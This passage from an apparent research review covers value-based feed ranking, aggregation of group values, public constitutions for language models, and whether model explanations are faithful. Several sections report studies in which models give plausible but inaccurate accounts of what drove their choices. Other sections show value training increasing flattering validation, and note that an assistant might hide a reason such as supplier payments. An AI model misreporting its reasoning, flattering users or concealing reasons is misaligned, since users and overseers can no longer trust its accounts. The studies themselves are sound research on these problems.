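People may also want things from a feed that conflict with the values they state. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults who built an ideal feed favoured accuracy and a balance of perspectives, neither of which is on Schwartz's list, but some also looked for ways to keep engaging content.

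A better test would follow people over time. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) did this in a field experiment that compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own. The researchers found significant effects on users' polarization, positive experiences and time spent on the platform. Nobody has yet run such an experiment with feeds that users rank by their own values.

### A larger library of values

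In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) gave users many more values to choose from. They collected 145 values from six published lists, three from general psychology and three about social media or recommendation systems. They removed values that can't be judged from a single post, such as diversity of content, and merged those that tended to occur in the same posts, which left 78. Like Schwartz's list, this library comes from researchers rather than a collection of opinions.

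A language model scores each post 0, 1 or 2 on each value the user has selected, and the browser extension ranks the posts by the same kind of weighted sum. The extension works on the live site and takes five to ten seconds to re-order a feed.

Ten of the 12 people who tried both the full library and one of the six lists preferred the library. In a larger study, 257 people each used either the library or a single list. People with the library often chose more specific values in place of broad ones. The average weight for "equality" was 0.50 among people with the one list that included it, but only 0.07 among people with the library, who could also choose "tolerance" or "broadminded". The library had counterparts for about two thirds of the values that people with a single list said were missing, but none for wealth or for some values tied to particular identities.

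These results are a reason to offer a long list, but they don't show that a long list produces better feeds. People with the full library used an average of 49% of its values, or about 38. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that recognition dropped as soon as people adjusted more than one value, so users of the library may have had little idea which of their choices moved a given post. Kolluri and colleagues didn't test whether users could tell. Some entries, such as "spam, reposts, bots", also aren't values in Schwartz's sense, though users understandably want to rank by them.

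Jahanbakhsh and colleagues prefer Schwartz's list partly because it describes which values conflict, but their formula doesn't use this information. A user can give both tradition and self-direction a weight of 1, and the system will add up the points for each. Participants tended only weakly to give similar weights to neighbouring values and different weights to opposite ones (average correlation −0.15).

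### What a weighted sum cannot express

The weights set fixed trade-offs between values. If tradition has a weight of 1 and personal security has a weight of 0.25, four points of security always make up for one point of tradition, regardless of the post's topic or what else it expresses. Fixed trade-offs make the ranking easy to predict but rule out some ordinary preferences.

Suppose someone likes people who are both proud of their work and modest about it. One post scores 6 for achievement and 0 for humility, another scores 0 and 6, and a third scores 3 on both. Whatever the weights, the third post's total is halfway between the other two, so it can at best tie for first, even though this person wants it most.

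A user also cannot rule something out completely, because a weight of −1 takes away at most six points, and high scores on other values can offset that. Users cannot set conditions either, such as seeing societal security and caring only in political posts, an example from Jahanbakhsh and colleagues. They suggest letting people describe such wishes in ordinary language or combine values with "and" and "or". More complex formulas could also capture these wishes, but would be harder to understand and control.

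### Weights that change with the situation

Some researchers keep the weighted sum but let the weights depend on the context. In *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems* (2025), Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt propose the formula

A(c, e) = W(c) · G(e)

G(e) gives how well option e serves each value, and is the same for everyone. W(c) contains one person's weights in context c. The dot stands for the same weighted sum as in the feed ranking.

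For example, suppose a fast route scores 9 for efficiency and 3 for ecology, and a slower one scores 4 and 9. On business trips, a traveller's weights are 0.8 for efficiency and 0.2 for ecology, so the fast route wins by 7.8 to 5.0. On holiday, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, so the slower route wins by 7.5 to 4.8. A system with a single set of weights would either choose the wrong route for one of these trips or treat the traveller as inconsistent.

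The system would learn the weights from pairs of options, given which one the person preferred and in what context. The researchers suggest limiting the number of contexts, for instance by grouping similar ones, because a model that uses the time of day might otherwise learn different weights for 9:00 and 9:01. They have published the design but no test of it. The weights can't be negative, so the system couldn't represent Jeff's wish to see less caring. Within each context it still uses a weighted sum, so a balanced option can't beat both extremes.

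Learning even one fixed set of weights from behaviour is difficult because many different weights can explain the same behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues tried it in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using simulations of firefighting and of choosing routes through a road network like Shanghai's. Their method assumes that agents act mainly on their values, which is a safer assumption for simulated drivers than for real ones.

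### Combining the weights of a group

A municipality has to choose one energy plan for all its residents, whereas a feed can be different for every user. Suppose 70 residents give landscape preservation a weight of 0.8 and energy independence a weight of 0.2, while 30 residents do the reverse. Plan A scores 10 for landscape and 0 for independence, plan B scores 0 for landscape and 10 for independence, and plan C is a compromise that scores 6 on both.

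One way to combine residents' weights is lp-regression, which *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes as covering a range from maximum utility to maximum fairness. In the simplest case, it chooses the group weight c that minimizes the sum of |wᵢ − c|ᵖ over all residents, where wᵢ is one resident's weight. A larger p gives more influence to the residents whose weights are furthest from c.

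| Setting | Group weight for landscape | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (the median) | 0.80 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| p = 2 (the average) | 0.62 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Very large p (midpoint of the extremes) | 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Including the minority in the average lowers the landscape weight from 0.80 to 0.62, but plan A still wins, and it scores only 2 by the minority's own weights. If the municipality makes ten similar decisions with the same averaged weights, the 30 residents lose all ten. The midpoint leads to the compromise, which scores 6 for everybody, but the midpoint depends only on the two most extreme residents. A single person with a landscape weight of 0 would move it to 0.4, and when a system has estimated the weights from a few sentences, the most extreme estimates are often mistakes.

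Rankings without numbers cause a further difficulty. Suppose three equal groups rank fairness, cost and independence. The first group puts them in that order, the second ranks cost, independence, fairness, and the third ranks independence, fairness, cost. Two thirds of people then put fairness above cost, two thirds put cost above independence, and two thirds put independence above fairness, so no single ranking can satisfy all three majorities.

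Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid a single average by dividing a society into groups with separate weights. Their program looks for groups whose weights predict each member's choices well and that differ enough to be worth separating. For the 100 residents above, it should find two groups, which would show the municipality that its residents are divided rather than all mildly in favor of the landscape. The researchers tested the program on data about train travel, where a company could offer each group something different. The municipality would still have to choose between its two groups.

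### Public principles for language models

A language model that millions of people use raises the same problem, because its developer trains it to behave broadly the same way for everyone. Some developers write principles in a document called a constitution instead of setting numerical weights. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model revises its answers to fit the principles and learns from the revisions. A model then evaluates further answers against the principles, and training rewards the better ones.

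In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a model's constitution. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the resulting model performed at least as well as one trained on the company's own principles. But the principles that most participants chose would also apply when people who had voted against them used the model. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) also point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that all the participants were from the United States. In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues proposed the moral graph, which records which of two values people consider wiser in a given situation. It keeps the context that a general vote on principles leaves out.

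Votes and comparisons don't show why people prefer something. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two answers politely ask what this means, and a rater prefers the longer one. The rater thought the shorter answer was dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the sentence in English. Someone who saw only the rater's choice might infer instead that chatbots should be thorough.

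Bell and colleagues had a language model write principles from two kinds of text: the reasons raters gave for preferring one answer to another, and people's general statements about how AI should behave. They grouped similar principles, had the model summarise each group, and kept ten of the resulting principles as a constitution. For comparison, they made a second constitution with an existing method that uses only the raters' choices. Of 51 people who read both, 41 preferred the first for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States.

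The raters' reasons may not explain this result, because the new constitution also drew on the general statements. Those statements added safety and fairness, which people rarely mention when comparing two harmless answers. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the new constitution. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, they showed no clear preference for those in the new constitution, and rated them slightly lower for fairness. The researchers conclude that the combination of principles matters. They also stress that their method only produces candidates, which the people affected should discuss and approve.

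### What people ask for

The general statements came from a survey of 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers in 75 countries, who described in two to five sentences how an AI model should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed the same answers and found that truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, while no other value reached 25%. Nobody asked for some of the general values on their list, such as forgiveness or meaning in life, which suggests that a list of what people value in life doesn't reliably show what they want from a chatbot.

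Even the agreement on truthfulness is partly superficial. Some people wanted the model to present all sides and let them decide, some wanted the expert consensus, and others wanted unpopular views without "political correctness". They would all accept a principle like "be truthful", but the model would still have to choose between these approaches when someone asked about a disputed subject.

People disagreed on other points. About 15% mentioned whether a model should seem human, and of these, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Safety restrictions came up in 11% of the answers, and 23% of those answers opposed them. Many people distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it may do on request. One wrote that it should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". A written principle can easily include that condition, which a weighted sum with fixed weights can't express.

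The numbers are approximate, since two people who labelled the same answers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.49). The answers were also short and probably reflect whatever came to mind first. Politeness may be missing from many of them because chatbots are already polite.

One could also record disagreements instead of settling them. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes public constitutions that mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. Underdetermined provisions leave a question open until the situation is known. Contested ones include the minority's wording next to the majority's, with equal standing. A disagreement counts as contested only if it is about values rather than facts, persists after informed discussion, and belongs to a group of people rather than to scattered individuals. The dispute over human-like chatbots might not meet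 the last condition, in which case letting each user choose a setting would be enough.

A model could respond to a contested provision by presenting several views, using the majority wording as a default that others can change, or referring the matter to a person. Beltoft and colleagues have only simulated the process. Their simulated constitution stayed stable even when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that people of good will held three quarters of the seats on the deciding body. This tests resistance to sabotage and provides little evidence of how well a real minority would fare.

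### Side effects of training on a value

Changing a feed's weight for caring leaves the other 18 weights unchanged. Training a language model is less precise. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tried to make eight open models express each of 15 values, such as honesty, creativity and privacy. For each value, they trained the models to prefer the one answer in a pair that expressed it. They also tried instructing the models to express the value.

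Training for one value often increased related ones. Models trained and instructed to express creativity also expressed innovation, and those given justice also expressed fairness. Every value also had the less welcome effect of increasing language that validated the user and showed empathy. Models refused more harmful requests when the value was empathy, honesty or privacy, and fewer when it was deception or violence. Creativity lowered refusals even more than deception and violence did, so a value that sounds harmless can still make a model less safe.

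Training may not be responsible for all the side effects, because the models tested for them also had the instruction. In conversational models, the instruction accounted for most of the increase in answers expressing the intended value. Mistral's conversational model expressed the value in 2.8% of its answers with neither training nor the instruction, 4.5% with training alone, 43% with the instruction alone and 49% with both. The training data was also uneven. For empathy, human annotators confirmed the value in only 38% of the examples they checked.

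*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* better isolates the effect of training. The researchers trained models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured how each changed the models' behaviour on 66 values. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted these changes, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the models' internal activity when they applied the values predicted them much better, with a correlation of 0.45. People who write or vote on a list of principles see only the descriptions, so they can't tell from the text what training on one principle will do to the others.

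The researchers also trained 64 versions of a model on six values each and pressured them to abandon those values. Versions whose six values had more similar internal representations tended to keep them better (correlation 0.43). But the researchers chose the values at random, and nobody has repeated the test with principles chosen by the public. If a divided public asks for values that a model represents very differently from one another, the trained model may follow them less reliably under pressure.

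## Explaining a decision by the values behind it

In 2022, the Delft researchers behind Axies suggested that an agent could explain a decision by telling the user it had inferred that they cared more about fairness than regional benefits. They listed this as a possible use for value lists and did not test it. Suppose an assistant recommends an energy plan to a resident of Súdwest-Fryslân and gives this reason. The explanation is correct only if three things are true:

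- The resident puts fairness above regional benefits.
- The recommended plan serves fairness better than the alternatives do.
- The assistant recommended the plan because of that ranking.

Each of these needs different evidence. The resident can best judge the ranking, although in the study with the chatbot Day, some people accepted doubtful estimates of their values because the reasons given were fluent. Whether the plan is fair depends on who pays and who benefits, which the resident can look into. But the resident can't tell from the explanation whether the ranking led to the recommendation, because that depends on how the software works.

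### Reading the reasons off a weighted sum

If the assistant chooses with a weighted sum, its developers can calculate how much each value contributed to the choice. To compare two plans, they multiply each value's weight by the difference between the plans' scores on that value. The numbers below are invented.

| Value | Weight | Plan A | Plan B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
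| Fairness | 0.5 | 7 | 6 | +0.5 |
| Regional benefits | 0.3 | 4 | 6 | −0.6 |
| Landscape preservation | 0.2 | 9 | 4 | +1.0 |

Plan A wins by 0.9, and landscape preservation made the difference despite having the lowest weight. Without it, plan B would win by 0.1. The resident does put fairness above regional benefits, and plan A is the fairer plan, but explaining the result by that ranking is wrong because plan A would still win by 0.3 if the two weights were swapped. An assistant should therefore base its explanation on how much each value contributed to the result, not just on which value has the highest weight.

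The contributions don't explain the scores themselves. In the feed-ranking experiments of Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, for example, a user could find out that caring added four points to a post's total, but not why GPT-4o had given the post a 4 for caring.

### When a language model explains its own choice

In many assistants, a language model makes the recommendation and also writes the reason for it, instead of calculating a sum. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. A plausible explanation may only sound reasonable to people, as *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) puts it.

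*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues we should doubt that these explanations are faithful, partly because language models lack access to the processes that generate their answers. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision. But some experiments suggest that models have more information about their own decisions than this argument implies.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters, such as one choosing between condos and another between refrigerators. The researchers gave each character random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height, and showed the models only the resulting choices. They then estimated the weights the models actually used and asked the models, in separate sessions, to state them. The stated and actual weights correlated at about 0.5. Models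 without this training could barely guess the weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01), so the trained models weren't just relying on common sense about what people like in a condo. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlation rose to about 0.75 for characters whose weights hadn't appeared in those examples.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied preferences that models already had. They asked four families of models to choose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The model also had to name the attribute that mattered most. From hundreds of such choices, the researchers fitted a weighted sum that predicts the probability of choosing option A:

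logit(p) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

The logit converts a probability p into a number that can take any value. Each d is the difference between the options on one attribute, from −2 to 2, and each β is the weight the model seems to give that attribute. As with the energy plans, the attribute's contribution is βd. The researchers took the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice as the driver of the decision.

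The fitted sum predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute the model named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time. The match rate ranged from 37% when GPT-5-nano chose software to 85% when GPT-5-mini used more reasoning to choose policies. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so their answers were nearly always plausible even when they didn't match the driver.

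Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the fitted sum. When the sum predicts the wrong choice, its driver supports the option that the model rejected, so a model that correctly names its reason will usually seem to be wrong. Even if all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the match rate among those choices would be about 76%, so the apparent driver would still differ from the attribute the model named in about one case in four.

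### Predicting what the model will do next

A good explanation should also help people predict how a model will decide similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age. Five other models predicted the first model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of the first. The researchers then measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

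gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are 80% correct without the explanation and 84% correct with it, the gain is 0.04/0.20, or 20%.

The gain was between 11% and 37%, depending on the model. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answer by models from other families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack. But in 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors got the answer wrong when given the explanation.

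Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%, compared with 43% for diagnosing diabetes. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who took that principle as the value behind the first decision would have predicted the second one wrongly. Explanations that cite a user's values are probably more like explanations of these dilemmas than of medical diagnoses, so the 6% figure is more relevant here.

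It is unclear how far larger models will solve the problem. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own prediction would change, and larger models were much better at it. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend among Qwen models but no clear one among proprietary models. Training models on the causes of their decisions may not be enough either. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), models learned to identify the factors that had influenced them but still struggled to mention those factors in their explanations.

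Asking a model what it values in general doesn't reliably show which values guide its decisions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models' answers to a values questionnaire with their decisions in 3,000 dilemmas and found only limited agreement. Agreement was also limited among the 47 people in the study.

A more direct test is to change the reason and see whether the decision changes. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, prompted small open models to choose between candidates, such as films, and to identify what was missing from one they had rejected. One model's stated reason for rejecting a film was that its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death, the model chose that film.

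In one of three experiments, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the other two showed no clear difference. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

One could test the energy assistant the same way by swapping fairness and regional benefits in the resident's ranking and asking for a new recommendation. If the assistant still recommends the same plan, the original ranking was not the deciding reason. A safer design would choose the plan with an explicit rule and use the language model only to put the result into words.

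### A robot that can justify its choice

The value-driven agent follows an explicit rule of this kind. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a robot that assists an elderly person and scores each possible action on seven duties, which play the role of values. A score is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.

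Suppose the patient's medication is due, the robot has already reminded them, and they have refused to take it. The robot could warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer immediately, look for another task, or charge its battery. The table leaves out three duties on which all four actions score zero, and two other actions that satisfy no duty.

| Action | Stay ready for work | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
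|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge the battery | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Warning the patient, looking for a task and charging would all tie at −1 if the duties had equal weights. The robot instead uses ten rules that a program derived from ethicists' judgements about pairs of actions. One rule ranks an action higher if it is at least one point better at preventing harm and isn't too much worse on certain other duties, so warning beats charging and looking for a task. Another rule ranks warning above notifying because warning violates the patient's autonomy less and the two are otherwise equal.

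To explain the choice, Liao and colleagues turn it into a set of arguments. Each of the four actions is supported by an argument that its consequences are acceptable. When a rule ranks one action above another, it creates an argument that attacks the argument for the lower-ranked action. Nothing attacks the argument for warning, so the robot accepts it. The robot can explain that it didn't charge its battery because preventing harm outweighed staying ready for work, even though the warning reduced the patient's autonomy. It doesn't mention doing good because warning and charging score the same on that duty.

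Liao and colleagues prove that these arguments support exactly the actions that the robot's decision procedure would choose. In their model, the explanation therefore can't cite a rule that played no part in the decision. They also give worked examples, but no experiment with people.

The proof also doesn't show that the patient shares the robot's priorities, which came from ethicists. A patient who refuses medication may care more about autonomy than those ethicists do. The scores also came from an ethicist's examples, so the patient could reasonably ask why a warning counts as preventing harm.

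### Explanations that cite preferences

In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues developed a way to explain the actions of agents that have beliefs, goals and plans. They added "valuings", which are positive or negative attitudes towards an action or its outcome. A valuing can be much narrower than a value in Schwartz's sense, such as a preference for good coffee over bad.

In one example, a visiting academic can get free but bad coffee from a kitchen, good coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or very good coffee from a shop if he has money. Each option is a branch of a tree and is labeled with the conditions it requires. To explain a trip to the shop, the program lists the conditions that made the trip possible, the conditions that ruled out other branches, and the preference for the shop over any branch that was still available. If Ann was out, the explanation would be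 that he had money, Ann wasn't in her office, and he preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's. It wouldn't compare the shop's coffee with Ann's, because hers wasn't available.

In the study, 109 people ranked five explanations of the agent's behaviour. The two they liked best both included valuings. One gave only a specific comparison, such as "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop". The other combined a valuing with a belief, for example that this was the best coffee available and that the agent had no money. People preferred the combined explanation in two of the three situations.

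A second survey, reported in Winikoff and Sidorenko's *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (2023), was closer to the Delft proposal. It asked people to imagine that a phone assistant had unexpectedly bought them a bus ticket home. One explanation was that no bicycle was available, the bus was the fastest option, and the assistant believed speed was "the most important factor for you". Including a valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11, compared with 2.3 for including a belief. The favourite explanation combined a valuing with a belief and left out the assistant's goals and the steps in its plan.

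These surveys show that people like explanations with valuings, but not that such explanations help them notice mistakes. In the bus story, the participants usually walked or cycled home, so speed may not have mattered most to them. Since the journey was imaginary, nobody could say whether the assistant had judged their priorities correctly.

### Leaving out private reasons

A full explanation can reveal private information. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) gives the example of Bella, who doesn't wear a mask at the office because the risk of infection is low and masks give her eczema. Bella can keep her eczema private by mentioning only the low risk to her colleague Alice, who cares about health and will find that reason sufficient.

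The researchers' Exanna agents automatically choose which facts to include in a reason. An agent learns rules such as "if there is no risk and I am with a colleague, don't wear a mask". Before giving a rule to another agent as its reason, it removes any private fact unrelated to either agent's values. The other agent takes the remaining facts into account and accepts the reason if its own rules could then lead to the same action.

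Tzeng and colleagues tested this in a simulated society of 200 agents, half of which cared only about health and half only about freedom. They compared this society with others whose agents shared either everything they knew or all the relevant rules.

| | Share everything | Share whole rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons that other agents accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Average payoff (−3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
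| Private information withheld | 0% | Almost 0% | 25% |

The agents withheld a quarter of their private information without losing acceptance. The improvement in acceptance, which the researchers describe as large, is large only relative to the small variation between simulation runs. The higher payoff may have come partly from the agents' behaviour, since Exanna agents learned to give up their own goals more often when others rejected their reasons. The simulation included no people, and the agents knew one another's values from the start, whereas real assistants would have to estimate them.

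Selecting reasons by the listener's values also makes an explanation less complete. If the risk rises slightly, Alice may expect Bella to put on a mask and be surprised when she doesn't. It is reasonable to leave out a reason to keep a medical condition private, but an assistant could also use this method to hide a reason that its user needs to know. If it recommended an energy plan partly because the supplier paid its developer, it should disclose this even to a user who cares only about fairness.

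### Effects on trust and understanding

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. One group received full explanations, which listed the relevant beliefs, goals and valuings. A second group received contrastive explanations, which gave only the reasons for choosing one action instead of another. A third group received no explanation. In the coffee example, a full explanation of why the agent fetched its own staff card has six parts, while a contrastive explanation of why it didn't borrow a colleague's card has two, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use that one.

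Winikoff analysed the responses of 104 people after checking for careless or inconsistent answers. People who read contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than people who read full ones. The contrastive group's median trust scores for the two systems were 3.5 and 3.67 out of 5, compared with 3.33 and 3.5 for the group without explanations. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations can reduce trust.

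The valuings may not be responsible for any of these effects, because the experiment didn't compare explanations with and without them. Participants also rated their own understanding, and people can give high ratings even when they have misunderstood. Since Winikoff treats both systems as trustworthy, the results can't show whether people would trust a faulty system less after reading its explanation.

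An experiment on justified trust would have to include mistakes. Researchers could give people a series of recommendations, some based on a wrong ranking of their values and others on a wrong assessment of a plan, then count how many mistakes people correct with and without explanations. To test understanding, they could ask people to predict the assistant's next recommendation, as Mayne and colleagues asked models to do. Participants would also need to be able to change the ranking and see the new result, to find out whether the ranking had led to the recommendation.

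### Whether specific names are easier to contest

Context-specific names for values should make it easier to dispute what an assistant says about a plan. If the assistant says a plan brings "regional benefits", a resident can object that the profits will go to a company elsewhere. It is harder to know what would count against the claim that a plan serves "universalism".

Specific names don't necessarily make the ranking easier to dispute, though. Crowd workers had trouble telling apart more than a fifth of the pairs of energy values, and a resident with the same trouble can hardly say that the assistant has ranked two values in the wrong order.

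The Delft group's example has this problem. For energy policy, "fairness" is on one group's list and partly covers "regional benefits", which is on the other's. A resident who wants the region to get its fair share of the profits would not know whether to agree that fairness matters more than regional benefits. The assistant could avoid some of this confusion by using a single list and showing each value's defining goal beside its name. The goal is especially necessary for a value like "distrust", because a resident would learn little from the name alone about why the assistant chose a plan.

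## Whether the estimates capture what people value

An estimate of someone's values is reliable if repeating the measurement gives a similar result, as when two annotators choose the same labels. It is valid if it matches what the person values. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilos too many is reliable but not valid. Reliability is easier to measure, because researchers can check it without going back to the people who wrote the texts.

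### Consistent but wrong

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found an extreme case of reliability without validity. The 25 language models answered 300 questions about their own behaviour, such as whether they refuse too many requests, 30 times each. Their answers formed five scales, each with an internal consistency of at least 0.93 out of 1. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' writing, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models' self-descriptions.

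This result is relevant to using one model to check another, but it doesn't show how well people know their own values, because it comes from AI models. On the responsiveness scale, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models, but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. Two models can therefore agree because they share a tendency that people lack. The Russian test of value labels has this weakness, since its reference labels came from texts on which two models agreed.

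Reliability still matters, because noise limits how valid a measure can be. In classical test theory, the highest correlation one can expect between two measures is

r_max = √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If value scores from short texts have a reliability of 0.5 and a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, their correlation would be at most about 0.63, even if both measured exactly the same thing. A moderate correlation with a questionnaire can therefore come from noise, from measuring the wrong thing, or both.

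Even a valid estimate of people's values can lead to a bad decision. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes a factory that pollutes a region but brings it jobs. One person supports the factory out of concern for the community, and another opposes it out of the same concern. An exact estimate of how much each of them cares about the community wouldn't show which decision either of them wants.

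### One misread sentence

An early mistake can go unnoticed in every later step. The participant in the worked energy case gave the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points, but explained only the 30 points for the market option, writing that companies and residents should work together. A language model could label this explanation as cost-effectiveness instead of cooperation. The mistake is plausible because, in Liscio and colleagues' data, 102 of the 197 labels for the market option are cost-effectiveness and only 35 are cooperation.

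An assistant then has to recommend one of two invented plans. In the first, a company builds a cheap wind park by itself, which scores 9 for cost-effectiveness and 3 for cooperation. In the second, the company builds one with a village, which scores 4 for cost-effectiveness and 8 for cooperation. The plans are equal on the other three values. The assistant divides the participant's value scores by 100 and uses the results as weights.

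| | Read correctly as cooperation | Misread as cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Score for cost-effectiveness | 70 | 100 |
| Score for cooperation | 80 | 80 |
| Distance between choices and reasons | 8 | 6 |
| Total for the company's park | 8.7 | 11.4 |
| Total for the joint park | 9.2 | 10.4 |
| Recommendation | Joint park | Company's park |
| Explanation | Cooperation matters most to you | Cost-effectiveness matters most to you |

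With the wrong label, the correction within an option changes nothing because cost-effectiveness already ranks first. The assistant therefore recommends the company's park to someone who asked for cooperation.

The explanation is wrong only about what the participant values. It accurately describes the calculation, so swapping the two weights would change the recommendation, as it should.

The mistake also makes the participant's reason appear to fit their choices better, reducing the distance between the two rankings from 8 to 6. The strategy of questioning the people with the largest distances would therefore be less likely to reach this participant than if the label had been right. The participant could spot the mistake at once, but only if the assistant showed them the sentence next to its label.

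Some labeling mistakes don't change the recommendation. If the joint park scored only 6 for cooperation, the assistant would recommend the company's park with either label. When Liscio and colleagues compared rankings based on a model's labels with rankings based on people's labels, the average distance was 1.88, with a standard deviation of 2.88. Since a distance can't be negative, this spread suggests that most rankings barely changed and a minority changed a lot. Mistakes probably most affect the rankings of people who write little. A single label decided this participant's ranking, while those who gave reasons wrote 3.7 motivations on average.

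### Whether stated reasons show what people value

Even a perfect label would show only what the participant wrote. The energy study relies on Scheffler's philosophical account of valuing in *Equality and Tradition*. As Liscio and colleagues present it, valuing something means having a favourable attitude towards it that involves both reason and emotion, treating it as a source of reasons, and thinking about it when it is relevant. One can value a colleague's leadership skills without wanting them for oneself, which counts against treating valuing as a form of desiring, as some philosophers do. Liscio and colleagues infer that if someone bases a choice on deliberation about their values, those values will show up in the reasons they give.

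That inference fails if people choose first and look for reasons afterwards. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argues that this usually happens with moral judgments. In his model, a quick intuition causes the judgment, and when someone asks for a justification, the person reasons more to defend the judgment than to find the truth.

Some of Haidt's evidence comes from a study in which Americans and Brazilians judged actions that were offensive but harmless, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants said nobody was hurt, but they still usually called the actions wrong. How much an action would bother them predicted their judgment better than what they said about harm. A resident of Súdwest-Fryslân might similarly dislike the sight of wind turbines and then write that they cost too much. The label "cost-effectiveness" would fit that sentence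 but misrepresent why the resident objects to the turbines.

A reason can also fit a choice without having caused it. Haidt discusses a study in which people who believed that life begins at conception generally opposed abortion. The researchers took the belief to be the cause, but Haidt points out that opposition to abortion could equally have produced the belief.

In *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, Fine (2006) replies that reasoning can sometimes interrupt an automatic judgment, and that a quick judgment may be the product of earlier reflection. Someone who thought hard about energy policy ten years ago may now react to a proposal immediately, and the reason they give afterwards may still correctly explain their reaction.

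The best recent evidence that people know their own reasons comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). In three of its studies, participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and those that best explained the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these participants were excluded.

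Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices and could earn money for judging them correctly. This is a reason to ask participants about their values instead of relying on outside evaluators as the energy study did. Morris and colleagues also found that only 40% of participants combined the attributes in a full weighted sum. The rest used shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important attribute. So a system could have the right weights for a person and still combine the attributes differently than the person does.

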